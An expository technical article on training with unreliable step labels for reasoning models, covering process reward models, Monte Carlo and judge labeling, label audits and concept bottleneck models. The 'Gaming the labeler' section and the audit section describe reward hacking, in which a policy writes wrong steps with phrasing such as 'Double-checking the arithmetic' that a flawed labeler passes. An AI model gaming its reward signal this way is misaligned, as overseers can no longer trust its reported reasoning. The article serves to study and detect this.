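# Supervising a model's intermediate reasoning with unreliable step labels

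## What intermediate supervision is and how its labels go wrong

Intermediate supervision trains a machine-learning model on something between its input and its final answer. A model that grades x-rays may learn to report bone spurs before it reports arthritis. A language model that solves word problems may get feedback on every line of its working as well as on the final number. *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* (2022) treats "intermediate", "auxiliary" and "deep" supervision as the same thing when the extra training signal attaches to a network's hidden layers. Language-model researchers mostly call the practice process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final answer.

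Judging each step of a model's reasoning, rather than only its answer, shows where the model went wrong and not just that it did. Many tasks come with an answer key, but few come with labels for the intermediate steps, so a person, a program, a sampling procedure or another model has to supply them. Each of these is a *labeler*, and labelers make mistakes. Some mistakes only slow learning down, while others teach the model to get good labels without doing the task. The effect depends a good deal on the kind of mistake and on what the label is used for.

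### One word problem, three kinds of label

A bakery bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls. It sells three quarters of the rolls in the morning at 2 dollars each and the rest in the afternoon at 1 dollar each. How much money does it take in? A language model writes the following trace, which is the term for the written reasoning before an answer:

1. 12 × 8 = 96 rolls in all.
2. Three quarters of 96 is 72 rolls sold in the morning.
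3. 96 − 72 = 34 rolls left for the afternoon.
4. The morning brings in 72 × 2 = 144 dollars.
5. The afternoon brings in 34 dollars, so the total is 144 + 34 = 178 dollars.

Step three is wrong. There are 24 rolls left, and the right total is 168 dollars.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts a set of human-named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one that reads knee x-rays using clinical concepts such as joint space narrowing. For the bakery problem, the concepts might be the number of rolls baked, the number sold in the morning, the number left over and the morning's takings. These labels describe the problem itself, not anyone's written working. The correct label for the number left over is 24, but an annotator who makes the subtraction slip will enter 34, and the model will be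 trained toward the wrong number.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of the trace. Its training labels are judgments, which should be right, right and wrong for the first three steps. Later labels depend on the convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark steps positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for a step that is subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. They used labels only up to the first wrong step, so step four would get none. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators for the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that would have to be undone to reach the solution. They counted that step and everything after it as incorrect, because each label records whether the steps so far are correct.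 Under that rule step four is wrong, even though 72 × 2 is 144 and the error in step three doesn't affect it. A labeler that judged each step alone would mark it correct. Two datasets can therefore label step four differently without either being mistaken, so an error rate for step labels means little unless the convention is known.

An auxiliary loss is a training term, added to the loss on the answer, that rewards matching intermediate targets. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies one to language models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words. During training, a second network (the decoder) has to reconstruct the first written step from the first vector, the second step from the second, and so on. For the bakery, the third target would be 96 − 72 = 24. If the targets came from the trace above, it would be 96 − 72 = 34. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate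 Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) discusses a related setting, in which networks learn to execute classic algorithms and the targets are snapshots of the algorithm's state, called "hints". For bubble sort, a hint contains the current order of the elements and the pair to compare next.

A mistake in step three therefore has a different effect depending on the method. A PRM's labeler judges the step, and a good labeler catches the mistake, but a method that takes its targets from worked solutions uses the mistaken step itself as the label.

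### Whether the answer must pass through the intermediate

Write x for the input, z for the intermediate (with parts z₁, z₂ and so on) and y for the answer. The three arrangements are:

- Concept bottleneck: x → z → y
- Written trace, scored by a PRM: x → z, then (x, z) → y
- Auxiliary loss, in its plain form: z ← x → y

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer only from its predicted concepts, z. One function, g, predicts the concepts from the input, and another, f, predicts the answer from the concepts, so y = f(g(x)). If a user overwrites a predicted 34 with 24, the predicted total can change. Koh and colleagues describe three ways to train g and f. In the independent version, f learns from the true concepts. In the sequential version, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. In the joint version, both learn together on the answer loss plus the concept loss weighted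 by λ.

The answer must pass through the layer z, but it may depend on more than the concepts the layer is named after. Concept predictions are usually real numbers, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that these soft values let through information that the concepts do not capture. For example, a prediction of 24.01 instead of 24.00 could carry information about the price of a roll. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) attributes the problem to joint training, which rewards g for encoding the answer as well as the concept.

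The policy (the model that produces the reasoning and the answer) writes the trace z, then writes the answer y with both the problem x and z as input. The answer may depend on the trace, but it doesn't have to. A policy could write 34 in step three and still finish with 168, and Uesato and colleagues caution that a verbalized trace need not represent the model's internal reasoning. The PRM scores the trace but takes no part in writing it or the answer. In notation lightly adapted from *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), it computes a score rₜ = σ(h(x, z₁ … zₜ)) for step t, where h is the network and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. If sₜ is the step label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, training minimizes the cross-entropy −sₜ log rₜ − (1 − sₜ) log(1 − rₜ). Lightman and colleagues score a whole trace by multiplying its step scores, so one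 very low step score makes the trace's score very low.

A plain auxiliary loss puts z on a side branch. The total loss is the answer loss plus λ times the loss on z, and the two predictions share only the layers beneath them. Koh and colleagues note that editing the predicted z in such a model doesn't change y. Some designs fall in between. In Wei and colleagues' method, the answer depends on the input and the hidden vectors, but the decoder that turns those vectors into text is removed after training. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a variant that also uses its decoder only during training. In networks that learn algorithms, the designer can discard each hint prediction or feed it into the next step. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova warn that a network may treat the hints as a separate task with no direct bearing on the output.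 Labels learned on a side branch may therefore have little effect on the answer, whether they are correct or wrong, like the 34.

### A target to imitate, a score to maximize

Training can use a label as a target, pushing the model's output toward it. For example, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions raises the probability of every token in the reference trace, whether or not its steps are correct. Concept losses and auxiliary losses also train the model to match labels, and a process reward model (PRM) is trained to reproduce the labeler's verdicts.

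Training can also use a label as a score. The policy proposes a step, the labeler or a PRM standing in for it returns a number, and training makes high-scoring proposals more likely. The policy receives only scores for the steps it wrote, with no correct step to imitate. Best-of-N maximizes a score without training the policy, by sampling N answers and keeping the one the scorer ranks highest. Lightman and colleagues evaluate their PRM this way.

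The code does not always show whether a procedure is imitation or maximization. In one procedure of Uesato and colleagues, the policy writes 96 candidates for the next step, continues from the one the PRM scores highest, and then trains on the finished solution by ordinary imitation. The loss is an imitation loss, but the procedure as a whole maximizes the PRM's score. How the items are chosen is a better guide. In pure imitation, the items and their labels, including the wrong labels, are fixed beforehand, whereas in maximization the policy's own output determines what the labeler judges next and can drift toward items the labeler misjudges.

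### Kinds of labeling error

A false positive is a wrong item that the labeler passes, such as 96 − 72 = 34 marked right. A false negative is a right item that the labeler rejects. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong items it passes, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of right items it rejects. Neither rate is a share of all labels, which matters when most steps are right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 steps are right, the FPR is 0.2 and the FNR is 0.1. The labeler rejects 90 right steps and passes 20 wrong ones, so 11% of its labels are wrong. It also rejects the other 80 wrong steps, so more than half of the 170 steps it rejects are right.

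Whether a label is a false positive depends on what it is meant to certify. Uesato and colleagues show a model's solution to a problem that asks how many face masks someone uses in two days if they go out three times a day and change masks twice per outing. The solution states that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reaches the correct answer, 12. Labeling it correct is accurate if the label certifies only the answer, but is a false positive if the label is supposed to certify the reasoning. Monte Carlo labeling, which *MM-PRM* (2025) describes as judging a step by the share of sampled continuations that reach the right answer, has a similar problem, because a continuation can correct a wrong step or make a mistake after a right one.

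Errors can also be random or systematic. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* for programs that check final answers, and it also applies to steps if the item includes the problem and the earlier steps. An error is random if it does not depend on the item once the item's true label is fixed. For example, an annotator who hits the wrong key one time in twenty makes random errors. The FPR and the FNR can differ even when errors are random. An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the item, such as its wording, length or topic. Human errors are often systematic. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, expect annotators to make more errors on items that are inherently hard.

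An exploitable error is a systematic false positive whose trigger the policy can learn to produce. If a labeler misjudges problems about fractions, its errors are systematic, but the policy can't exploit them because it doesn't choose its problems. A labeler that passes any step beginning "Double-checking the arithmetic" is exploitable because the policy can write those words in any step. Systematic false negatives are usually less harmful. If a labeler rejects correct steps that write three quarters as 0.75, the policy can stop writing 0.75. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, conclude from a survey of 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

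### What random errors do to the labels

Let q be the probability that a step is truly right, given everything visible about it. The labeler passes the step in two cases. The step is right and the labeler does not reject it, which has probability q × (1 − FNR). Or the step is wrong and the labeler passes it anyway, which has probability (1 − q) × FPR. Add the two and collect the terms in q:

P(labeled right) = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × q = FPR + J × P(truly right)

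The factor J = 1 − FPR − FNR is Youden's index, which *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) credits to a 1950 paper by Youden. J is 1 for a perfect labeler and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. When J is negative, the labeler is more likely to pass a wrong step than a right one.

With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, J is 0.7. The labeler passes a step that is 90% likely to be right with probability 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.83, and one that is 30% likely to be right with probability 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.41. The gap between the steps shrinks from 60 points to 42, so a learner needs more labels to tell them apart, but the step more likely to be right is still more likely to pass.

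These label errors do change the correct cut-off, though. A step with a 50% chance of being right now receives a passing label 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 55% of the time, so a PRM that has learned the labels perfectly should accept steps that score above 0.55. If its user keeps the customary 0.5, it will also accept steps with as little as a 43% chance of being right. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derive the general cut-off, (1 − FNR + FPR)/2, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. Anyone who knows both error rates can use this cut-off, or can correct the score itself by subtracting the FPR and dividing by J.

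When the two rates are equal, no correction is needed. Call the common rate e, with e below one half. Then J = 1 − 2e, and a step with even odds of being right gets a pass with probability e + (1 − 2e)/2, which is still one half. Menon and colleagues prove that the cut-off at one half stays correct even if e varies from item to item, so the result also covers some systematic errors. But it doesn't guarantee that steps stay in the right order. Suppose a hard step is 90% likely to be right and the labeler flips 40% of labels on such steps, while an easy step is 60% likely to be right and the labeler flips 5%. The hard step gets a pass 58% of the time and the easy one 59%. Both are correctly above one half, but the easy step now ranks higher, which is a problem for Best-of-N because it depends on the order.

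An exploitable error violates a different assumption of the calculation, that the rates are constant. Suppose the labeler above also passes every step that contains a certain phrase, and that a share s of both correct and incorrect steps contain it. Then J falls to 0.7 × (1 − s). With the phrase in 1% of steps, J is 0.693, and the change would be hard to detect in an audit. If training rewards the phrase until every step contains it, J falls to 0.

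### Gaming the labeler

A model games the labeler when it produces incorrect steps that the labeler approves. This is a form of reward hacking, which Egashira and colleagues define as exploiting loopholes in a reward function to get high reward without solving the intended task. Under this definition the model need not intend to exploit anything, because training that reinforces whatever scored well is enough to cause it.

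Gaming a labeler is different from making a plain error. A model that writes 96 − 72 = 34 because it subtracts badly would do so under any labeler, and if the labeler passes the step, that is just a false positive. A model games the labeler only when the labeler's approval helps explain why the model wrote the step. For example, it might write "Double-checking the arithmetic" before a wrong subtraction because steps with that opening have scored well.

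A model can also learn a labeler's mistakes by imitation, which is a different problem. If the annotators consistently take "three quarters" of a number by dividing it by three, a CBM trained on their labels will predict 32 morning rolls instead of 72. This training doesn't search for outputs that win approval, and correcting the labels would remove the cause of the error.

With a PRM, a labeling mistake can easily lead to gaming. If a labeler passes every "double-checking" step, a PRM trained on its labels learns the same mistake. A policy trained to maximize the PRM's scores can then exploit that mistake, even if the labeler never judged any of the policy's steps.

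## Making step labels and measuring how often they are wrong

Step labels come from four main sources: people who read the solution, rollouts sampled from each step, other models acting as judges, and programs that check a step exactly. These sources differ widely in cost, and each tends to have its own bias.

### Human labels and the 20% figure

PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues built to train their PRM, is the best-known collection of human step labels. It covers solutions to MATH, a set of competition-level mathematics problems. The researchers collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After they dropped quality-control labels and those where the labeler could not complete the task, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained. They showed labelers the correct final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them toward one route. To qualify, a labeler had to match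 the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. This test is loose, because someone who matches 23 of 30 could, at 95% confidence, have a true rate anywhere from 58% to 90%.

For about 95% of the data, the researchers mainly picked solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current PRM rated highly, so the solutions are not typical of the model's output. Only 14% of the labeled solutions end correctly, although 73% of the steps are labeled correct. Since a PRM rated these solutions highly despite their mistakes, people probably find the mistakes harder to spot than average ones.

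Later papers often put the share of wrong labels in PRM800K at about 20%. Gupta and Joshi repeat the figure and cite *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model. That report mentions the figure in one sentence while arguing for training methods that tolerate noise, and a footnote links to a comment on the dataset's GitHub page. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/prm800k issues and pull requests*, a public index, lists the thread as "Question about the correctness of step-level rating", with three comments. *DeepSeekMath* describes no audit of its own, so the figure has no sample size, margin of error, or split between false positives and false negatives.

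J depends a good deal on how the mistakes split between false positives and false negatives. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and 73% of all labels are passes. J is 0.57 if every mistake is a false positive (an FPR of 43%), 0.79 if every mistake is a false negative (an FNR of 21%), and 0.49 if the mistakes are split evenly.

Uesato and colleagues worked on a smaller scale and showed annotators a reference solution. They had 20% of the solutions labeled twice, then dropped the labels from annotators who agreed poorly with others, along with problems that annotators flagged as ambiguous. This filtering removed about a fifth of the data and left 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

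### ProcessBench

To test labelers and PRMs, researchers need step labels more reliable than these. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, and two Olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked it as error-free. Even they hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

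ProcessBench had three annotators judge each solution. If they disagreed, more joined, up to five in total, until three gave the same answer. It discarded the solutions that never got three matching answers, which were about 30% of the data. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases on which experts disagree, so a labeler will probably do worse on ordinary data than its ProcessBench score suggests.

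The annotators also disagreed more about flawed solutions than about correct ones. Among the solutions that were kept, the first three annotators were unanimous on 80% to 96% of the correct ones, depending on the problem set, but on only 48% to 67% of the flawed ones. People seem to find it harder to locate an error than to recognize a correct solution, so labels from a single annotator are probably least reliable around wrong steps.

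ProcessBench scores a labeler by its accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must name exactly the right step, and its accuracy on correct solutions, where it must report no error. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × A(flawed) × A(correct) / (A(flawed) + A(correct))

A labeler that approves everything gets 100% on correct solutions and 0% on flawed ones, so its F1 is 0. Neither accuracy converts directly into an error rate per step. A labeler that flags an error one step late gets no credit for that solution, and one that rejects 5% of correct steps at random will approve only 66% of correct eight-step solutions.

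ProcessBench also shows that solutions with correct final answers can often contain wrong steps, which is a problem for any method that infers step labels from answers. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

### Monte Carlo labeling

Monte Carlo labeling needs an answer key but no human reader. A model called the completer continues the solution K times from step t. Let aᵢ be the answer that rollout i reaches and a* the known answer, and let 1[aᵢ = a*] equal 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. The soft estimate is the share of rollouts that succeed, and the hard estimate asks only whether any did:

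- Soft: cₜ = (1/K) × Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a*]
- Hard: hₜ = 1 if cₜ > 0, and 0 otherwise

If two of eight rollouts succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

Labeling steps with rollouts takes a lot of computing. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, point out that eight rollouts per step add up to 80 for a ten-step solution. The survey by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues describes OmegaPRM, which needs fewer rollouts because it looks for the first error by repeated halving. For ten steps, this takes about four checks, or 32 rollouts at eight per check, but one misleading check sends the search to the wrong half.

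Both estimates measure whether the completer can still reach the correct answer, not whether the step is right. In the bakery problem, a rollout that starts after "96 − 72 = 34" may redo the subtraction correctly and still reach 168 dollars, so the wrong step passes. The correct step that finds 72 morning rolls fails if every rollout contains a later mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes such errors as dependent on the policy that generates the rollouts, so a different completer can give the same step a different label.

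Suppose rollouts from a wrong step reach the correct answer 10% of the time, and rollouts from a right step reach it 20% of the time. Hard estimation labels a step right if at least one of its K rollouts reaches the correct answer, so the FPR is 1 − 0.9^K and the FNR is 0.8^K. Subtracting both from 1 gives J = 0.9^K − 0.8^K.

| Rollouts K | Wrong steps that pass | Right steps that fail | J |
|---|---|---|---|
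| 1 | 10% | 80% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 34% | 41% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 47% | 26% | 0.27 |
| 8 | 57% | 17% | 0.26 |
| 16 | 81% | 3% | 0.16 |
| 32 | 97% | 0.1% | 0.03 |

J peaks near K = 6 and then falls, so extra sampling makes the hard labels worse. With enough attempts, almost every wrong step leads to a correct answer at least once. The soft estimate doesn't have this problem, because it settles toward 0.1 for the wrong step and 0.2 for the right one. Requiring five successes out of 32 instead of one raises J from 0.03 to 0.58. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), a widely copied version of the method, compared its labels with human ones and found that only the soft labels moved closer to the human labels as K grew.

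In practice, though, a higher threshold can hurt. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) made eight rollouts per step and trained PRMs with thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8. Results got worse as the threshold rose, and they recommend passing a step if any rollout succeeds. One possible reason is that success rates are lower on hard problems. If rollouts succeed 10% of the time from a right step and 1% from a wrong one, accepting any success out of eight gives a J of 0.49, while requiring two gives 0.18.

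No single threshold suits both cases. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) instead compares each step's success rate with that of the steps before it. It uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 only for the first step or when the earlier steps had no successful rollouts.

Errors in Monte Carlo labels are therefore systematic. Ding and colleagues ran four open models as completers on ProcessBench and compared the first error each one found with the human label. Completers that placed the first error too early did so mostly on questions they rarely solved. The stronger Qwen models placed it too late mostly on questions they usually solved, where they could repair mistakes. The Llama models placed it too late at all levels of difficulty. A better completer thus places the first error too early less often, but may place it too late more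 often.

Hard estimation is also more likely to reject a correct step when more steps remain. Suppose each later step is correct 70% of the time and errors are never repaired. Rollouts from a correct step with seven steps left then succeed 8% of the time, so hard estimation with K = 8 rejects that step about half the time. It almost never rejects a correct step with only one step left.

Errors in checking the final answer add to this. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a set of MATH problems and accepted no wrong ones. This checker would count some successful rollouts as failures.

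*Math-Shepherd* also labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand, and its hard labels with K = 4 agreed with 86% of the hand labels. Sampling error alone is about plus or minus five percentage points. Accuracy is also a poor guide when most steps are right. If 86% of the steps were right, a labeler that marked every step as right would also score 86%.

### Model judges and exact checkers

A judge is a language model told to read a solution and mark each step. It can label a whole solution in one response instead of dozens of rollouts, and it doesn't need an answer key, which makes it attractive outside mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that human labels for long solutions cost more in law and medicine, so developers there often use model labels.

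Judges tend to accept too much. On Omni-MATH, Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct approved 91% of correct solutions but located the first error in only 37% of flawed ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 92% and 75% on the same measures. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, was an exception to the tendency, approving only 68% of correct solutions and locating the first error in 56% of flawed ones. These models date from 2024 and newer judges should do better, but the spread is a reason to measure each judge's two error rates separately.

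Programs can check steps exactly, but only for a narrow range of errors. A calculator rejects 96 − 72 = 34 every time, with almost no computation. But it accepts 96 ÷ 3 = 32 even if the solution gives this as three quarters of the 96 rolls, because the arithmetic is correct and the mistake is in interpreting the problem.

Formal tools can cover more of the reasoning. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses them to label steps because human labels and rollouts are expensive and noisy. According to Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, the tools include Z3, which solves logical constraints, and Isabelle, which checks proofs. If a step is already in formal language, the verdict is exact. A step in ordinary prose must be translated first, and a mistranslation can make a correct step fail or an incorrect one pass. Gupta and Joshi cite a pipeline that translates final answers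 into formal statements and tries to prove them. About 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Steps that can't be translated get no label, so the labeled data contains disproportionately more of the kinds of reasoning the tool can handle.

### Comparing the sources, and keeping only what two agree on

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from people, rollouts and a judge. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on picking the best of eight solutions (Best-of-8), where only the final answer counts.

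| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8, average % correct | ProcessBench, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (their own data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels did best at locating errors, with the fewest solutions. They can't be compared directly with the other labels, because PRM800K contains different solutions, which researchers chose to be hard to judge. Only the judge's labels and the second Monte Carlo set cover the same solutions, and on those the judge's labels did better by about six points of F1.

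The order changes on Best-of-8, but the differences are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of these PRMs. Best-of-8 also gives full credit for a correct answer with flawed steps, the kind of solution that Monte Carlo labeling tends to accept. On ProcessBench solutions of that kind, a PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data located 4% of the errors and one trained on PRM800K located 38%, a difference that Best-of-N scores alone would not reveal.

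Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the judge and the rollouts agreed on the location of the first error, which left about 40% of the 860,000. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. In a larger run, filtering cut three million solutions to 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. They suggest that soft labels make correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart, because many fully correct steps get a value below 1.

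Filtering, which keeps only the steps on which the Monte Carlo labeler and the judge agree, might not give better labels than the judge alone. Suppose the labeler is the one from the example, with K = 8, the judge has an assumed FPR of 0.3 and FNR of 0.05, and their errors are independent given whether the step is right. Both pass a wrong step with probability 0.57 × 0.3 = 0.17, and both reject it with probability 0.43 × 0.7 = 0.30, so 36% of the wrong steps on which they agree pass. The same calculation for right steps gives an FNR of 1%. J is then 0.63, far above the 0.26 for rollouts alone but slightly below the judge's 0.65.

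Filtering also changes the mix of steps. In this example it keeps 80% of right steps but only 47% of wrong ones. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* found that agreement filtering changed the distribution of solution lengths, which hurt PRMs that write a critique before scoring. And if both sources mislabel a step in the same way, the filter keeps the mistake. Two judges are especially likely to share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a panel of nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. A judge and a set of rollouts should share fewer mistakes because they work differently, but both can be unreliable on hard problems.

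### Auditing the labels

An audit compares a sample of labels with judgments the auditor trusts. Those judgments must follow the same convention as the labels, including how to label steps after the first error.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* reports an audit in which researchers inspected 450 step labels from 150 examples and corrected 46 of them (10.2%). If the labels were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 8% to 13%. This overall error rate is useful, but J can't be calculated from it alone. Reviewers who see the existing label may also accept it too readily, so it is better for them to judge each step without it.

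The sample used to measure label error should be random, ideally with one solution per problem, because labeling errors cluster within problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight rollouts of the same problem. By the standard formula, m items with correlation ρ carry as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, so eight such rollouts carry as much as about 1.7 independent rollouts.

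Checking only labels that look suspicious doesn't give an error rate. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* used an algorithm to flag likely errors in ten well-known datasets, and human checkers confirmed only 51% of the flags.

**Making the trusted judgments.** At least two qualified people should judge each step independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Even a low reviewer error rate can badly distort the measured FPR when wrong steps are rare. Suppose 900 of 1,000 steps are right and a single reviewer misjudges 5% of steps at random. The reviewer calls 140 steps wrong, of which 45 are really right. A perfect labeler would pass those 45 and appear to have an FPR of 32%.

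Uesato and colleagues gave a range for the share of flawed traces. The low end counts an error only if both raters saw one, and the high end counts an error if either did. For one of their models, the share was 12.1%, with a range from 4.6% to 19.6%. The range shows how much the result depends on disputed steps, which discarding those steps would hide.

**Choosing the size.** *Software Entity Recognition with Noise-Robust Learning* (2023), which deals with labels for software terms in text, sized its check for 95% confidence and a margin of five percentage points. It found 9.17% of its automatic labels wrong. For step labels, the auditor should apply such a target to right and wrong steps separately. With an expected error rate p and a margin m, the number needed is

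n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Suppose the FPR is about 0.2 and the auditor wants to estimate it to within five percentage points. The auditor then needs n = 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05², or 246 *wrong* steps. If one step in ten is wrong, that requires a random sample of about 2,460 steps. The other 2,214 or so steps are right, and if the FNR is about 0.1, they are enough to estimate it to within roughly one percentage point. J is then 0.70, plus or minus about 0.05.

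A random sample of 250 steps would contain only about 25 wrong ones. If the labeler passed five of those, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the FPR would run from 7% to 41%. This type of interval suits small samples. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), another study of label errors, uses it alongside the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. When an audit includes many steps per solution, the bootstrap should resample whole problems to reflect the clustering of steps within them.

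An auditor can save work by oversampling solutions with wrong answers, since nearly all of them contain a wrong step, and then reweighting the results to the original proportions. But the auditor also needs a sizable sample of solutions with right answers, because Monte Carlo labeling is most likely to mark flawed steps as correct in those solutions.

**Looking for patterns.** The last stage tests whether the errors are random. The auditor checks whether the share of truly wrong steps that pass varies with difficulty, position in the solution, length or writing style, then does the same for the share of truly right steps that are rejected. For Monte Carlo labels, the completer's success rate on the whole problem is a natural measure of difficulty. Hard problems also tend to have longer solutions, so a logistic regression that includes all four properties helps to separate their effects.

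This stage needs more data than estimating the overall rates. If 246 wrong steps are split evenly between easy and hard problems, and the FPR is 10% on one half and 30% on the other, the measured gap is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Measuring a gap to within five points takes about 490 wrong steps in each half when the FPR is near 0.2. An audit that finds no pattern may have been too small to detect one.

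A direct experiment is a more sensitive test of whether length and style affect the labels. The auditor takes wrong steps that the labeler rejected, rewrites them without fixing the error, and submits them again. One version might be longer, and another might open with "Double-checking the arithmetic". If the rewritten steps pass much more often than unchanged copies do when resubmitted, the labeler is approving them because of their wording. A policy could learn to write the same way, so the auditor needs to repeat the audit on the policy's own outputs once training begins.

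## Training concept predictors on wrong concept labels

In a concept bottleneck model, the concept predictor g learns from concept labels to recognize each concept in the input. In some versions, the answer predictor f also learns from those labels how to predict the answer from the concepts. A wrong label can therefore damage both predictors, and how much it hurts the answer depends on how the developer trains them.

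### Concept training and correction by a person

Besides knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. The model has to identify the species, and its concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing color and beak shape. The original attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers replaced them with the majority label for each species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow received that label. Later experiments treat these labels as clean, even though they apply to photographs in which the bird's wings are hidden.

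The design's main attraction is intervention, in which a person corrects wrong concepts before f computes the answer. Researchers usually simulate the person by copying in the true labels. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

How much correcting concepts helps depends on whether training is independent, sequential or joint. Independent training benefits most from corrections because f learns from true concepts. Joint training lets the model adjust its concepts to suit the answer, which helps when nobody corrects them. On CUB, the joint model misnamed 19.9% of birds, the independent model 24.0%, and an ordinary network with no concept training 17.5%. But when Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss too little weight in a joint x-ray model, correcting its concepts made its answers slightly worse.

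### Random flips on birds and animals

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped concept labels at random before training. Every label had the same chance of being flipped, which they varied from 10% to 40%. They used two datasets, CUB and AwA2. AwA2 has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes. Their main experiments used independent training, with a single linear layer for f.

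With clean CUB labels, this model got 96.5% of concepts and 74.3% of species right. With 40% of labels flipped, it still got 85.4% of concepts right but only 4.0% of species. The results for all three training methods on CUB were:

| Labels flipped | Species right, independent | Species right, sequential | Species right, joint | Concepts right, independent and sequential | Concepts right, joint |
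|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 75.2% | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 59.3% | 69.2% | 91.6% | 78.4% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 47.0% | 59.8% | 89.1% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 50.1% | 85.4% | 57.3% |

Concept accuracy is averaged over 112 concepts, so a high percentage can still mean many mistakes per image. At 96.5%, the model gets about 4 concepts wrong per image, and at 85.4% it gets about 16 wrong. Many bird species differ in only a few attributes, so 16 mistakes can easily lead to the wrong species.

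The number of concept mistakes explains only part of the drop in accuracy. On AwA2, the model trained on clean labels got about 18 of 85 concepts wrong per image and named 86% of the animals correctly. The model trained with 40% of concept labels flipped got about 21 wrong and named only 42% correctly. Three more mistakes per image could hardly do that much harm unless they fell on important concepts or f had also learned badly, and Park and colleagues found evidence of both.

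The researchers call a concept susceptible if flips reduce its accuracy by more than the average. About 23% of concepts qualify. With 40% of labels flipped on CUB, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. Mostly the same concepts were susceptible when the researchers repeated the experiment with different random flips. The susceptible concepts also mattered most to the answer. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most weight in f were all susceptible.

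The researchers suggest that these concepts are ambiguous, and that flipped labels make rare but informative concepts harder to learn. Rarity could also explain why accuracy on them fell below 50%, which is worse than chance. If most attributes are absent from most birds, a poorly trained model may tend to answer "absent", which would be right for most attributes but wrong for the ones that distinguish the bird.

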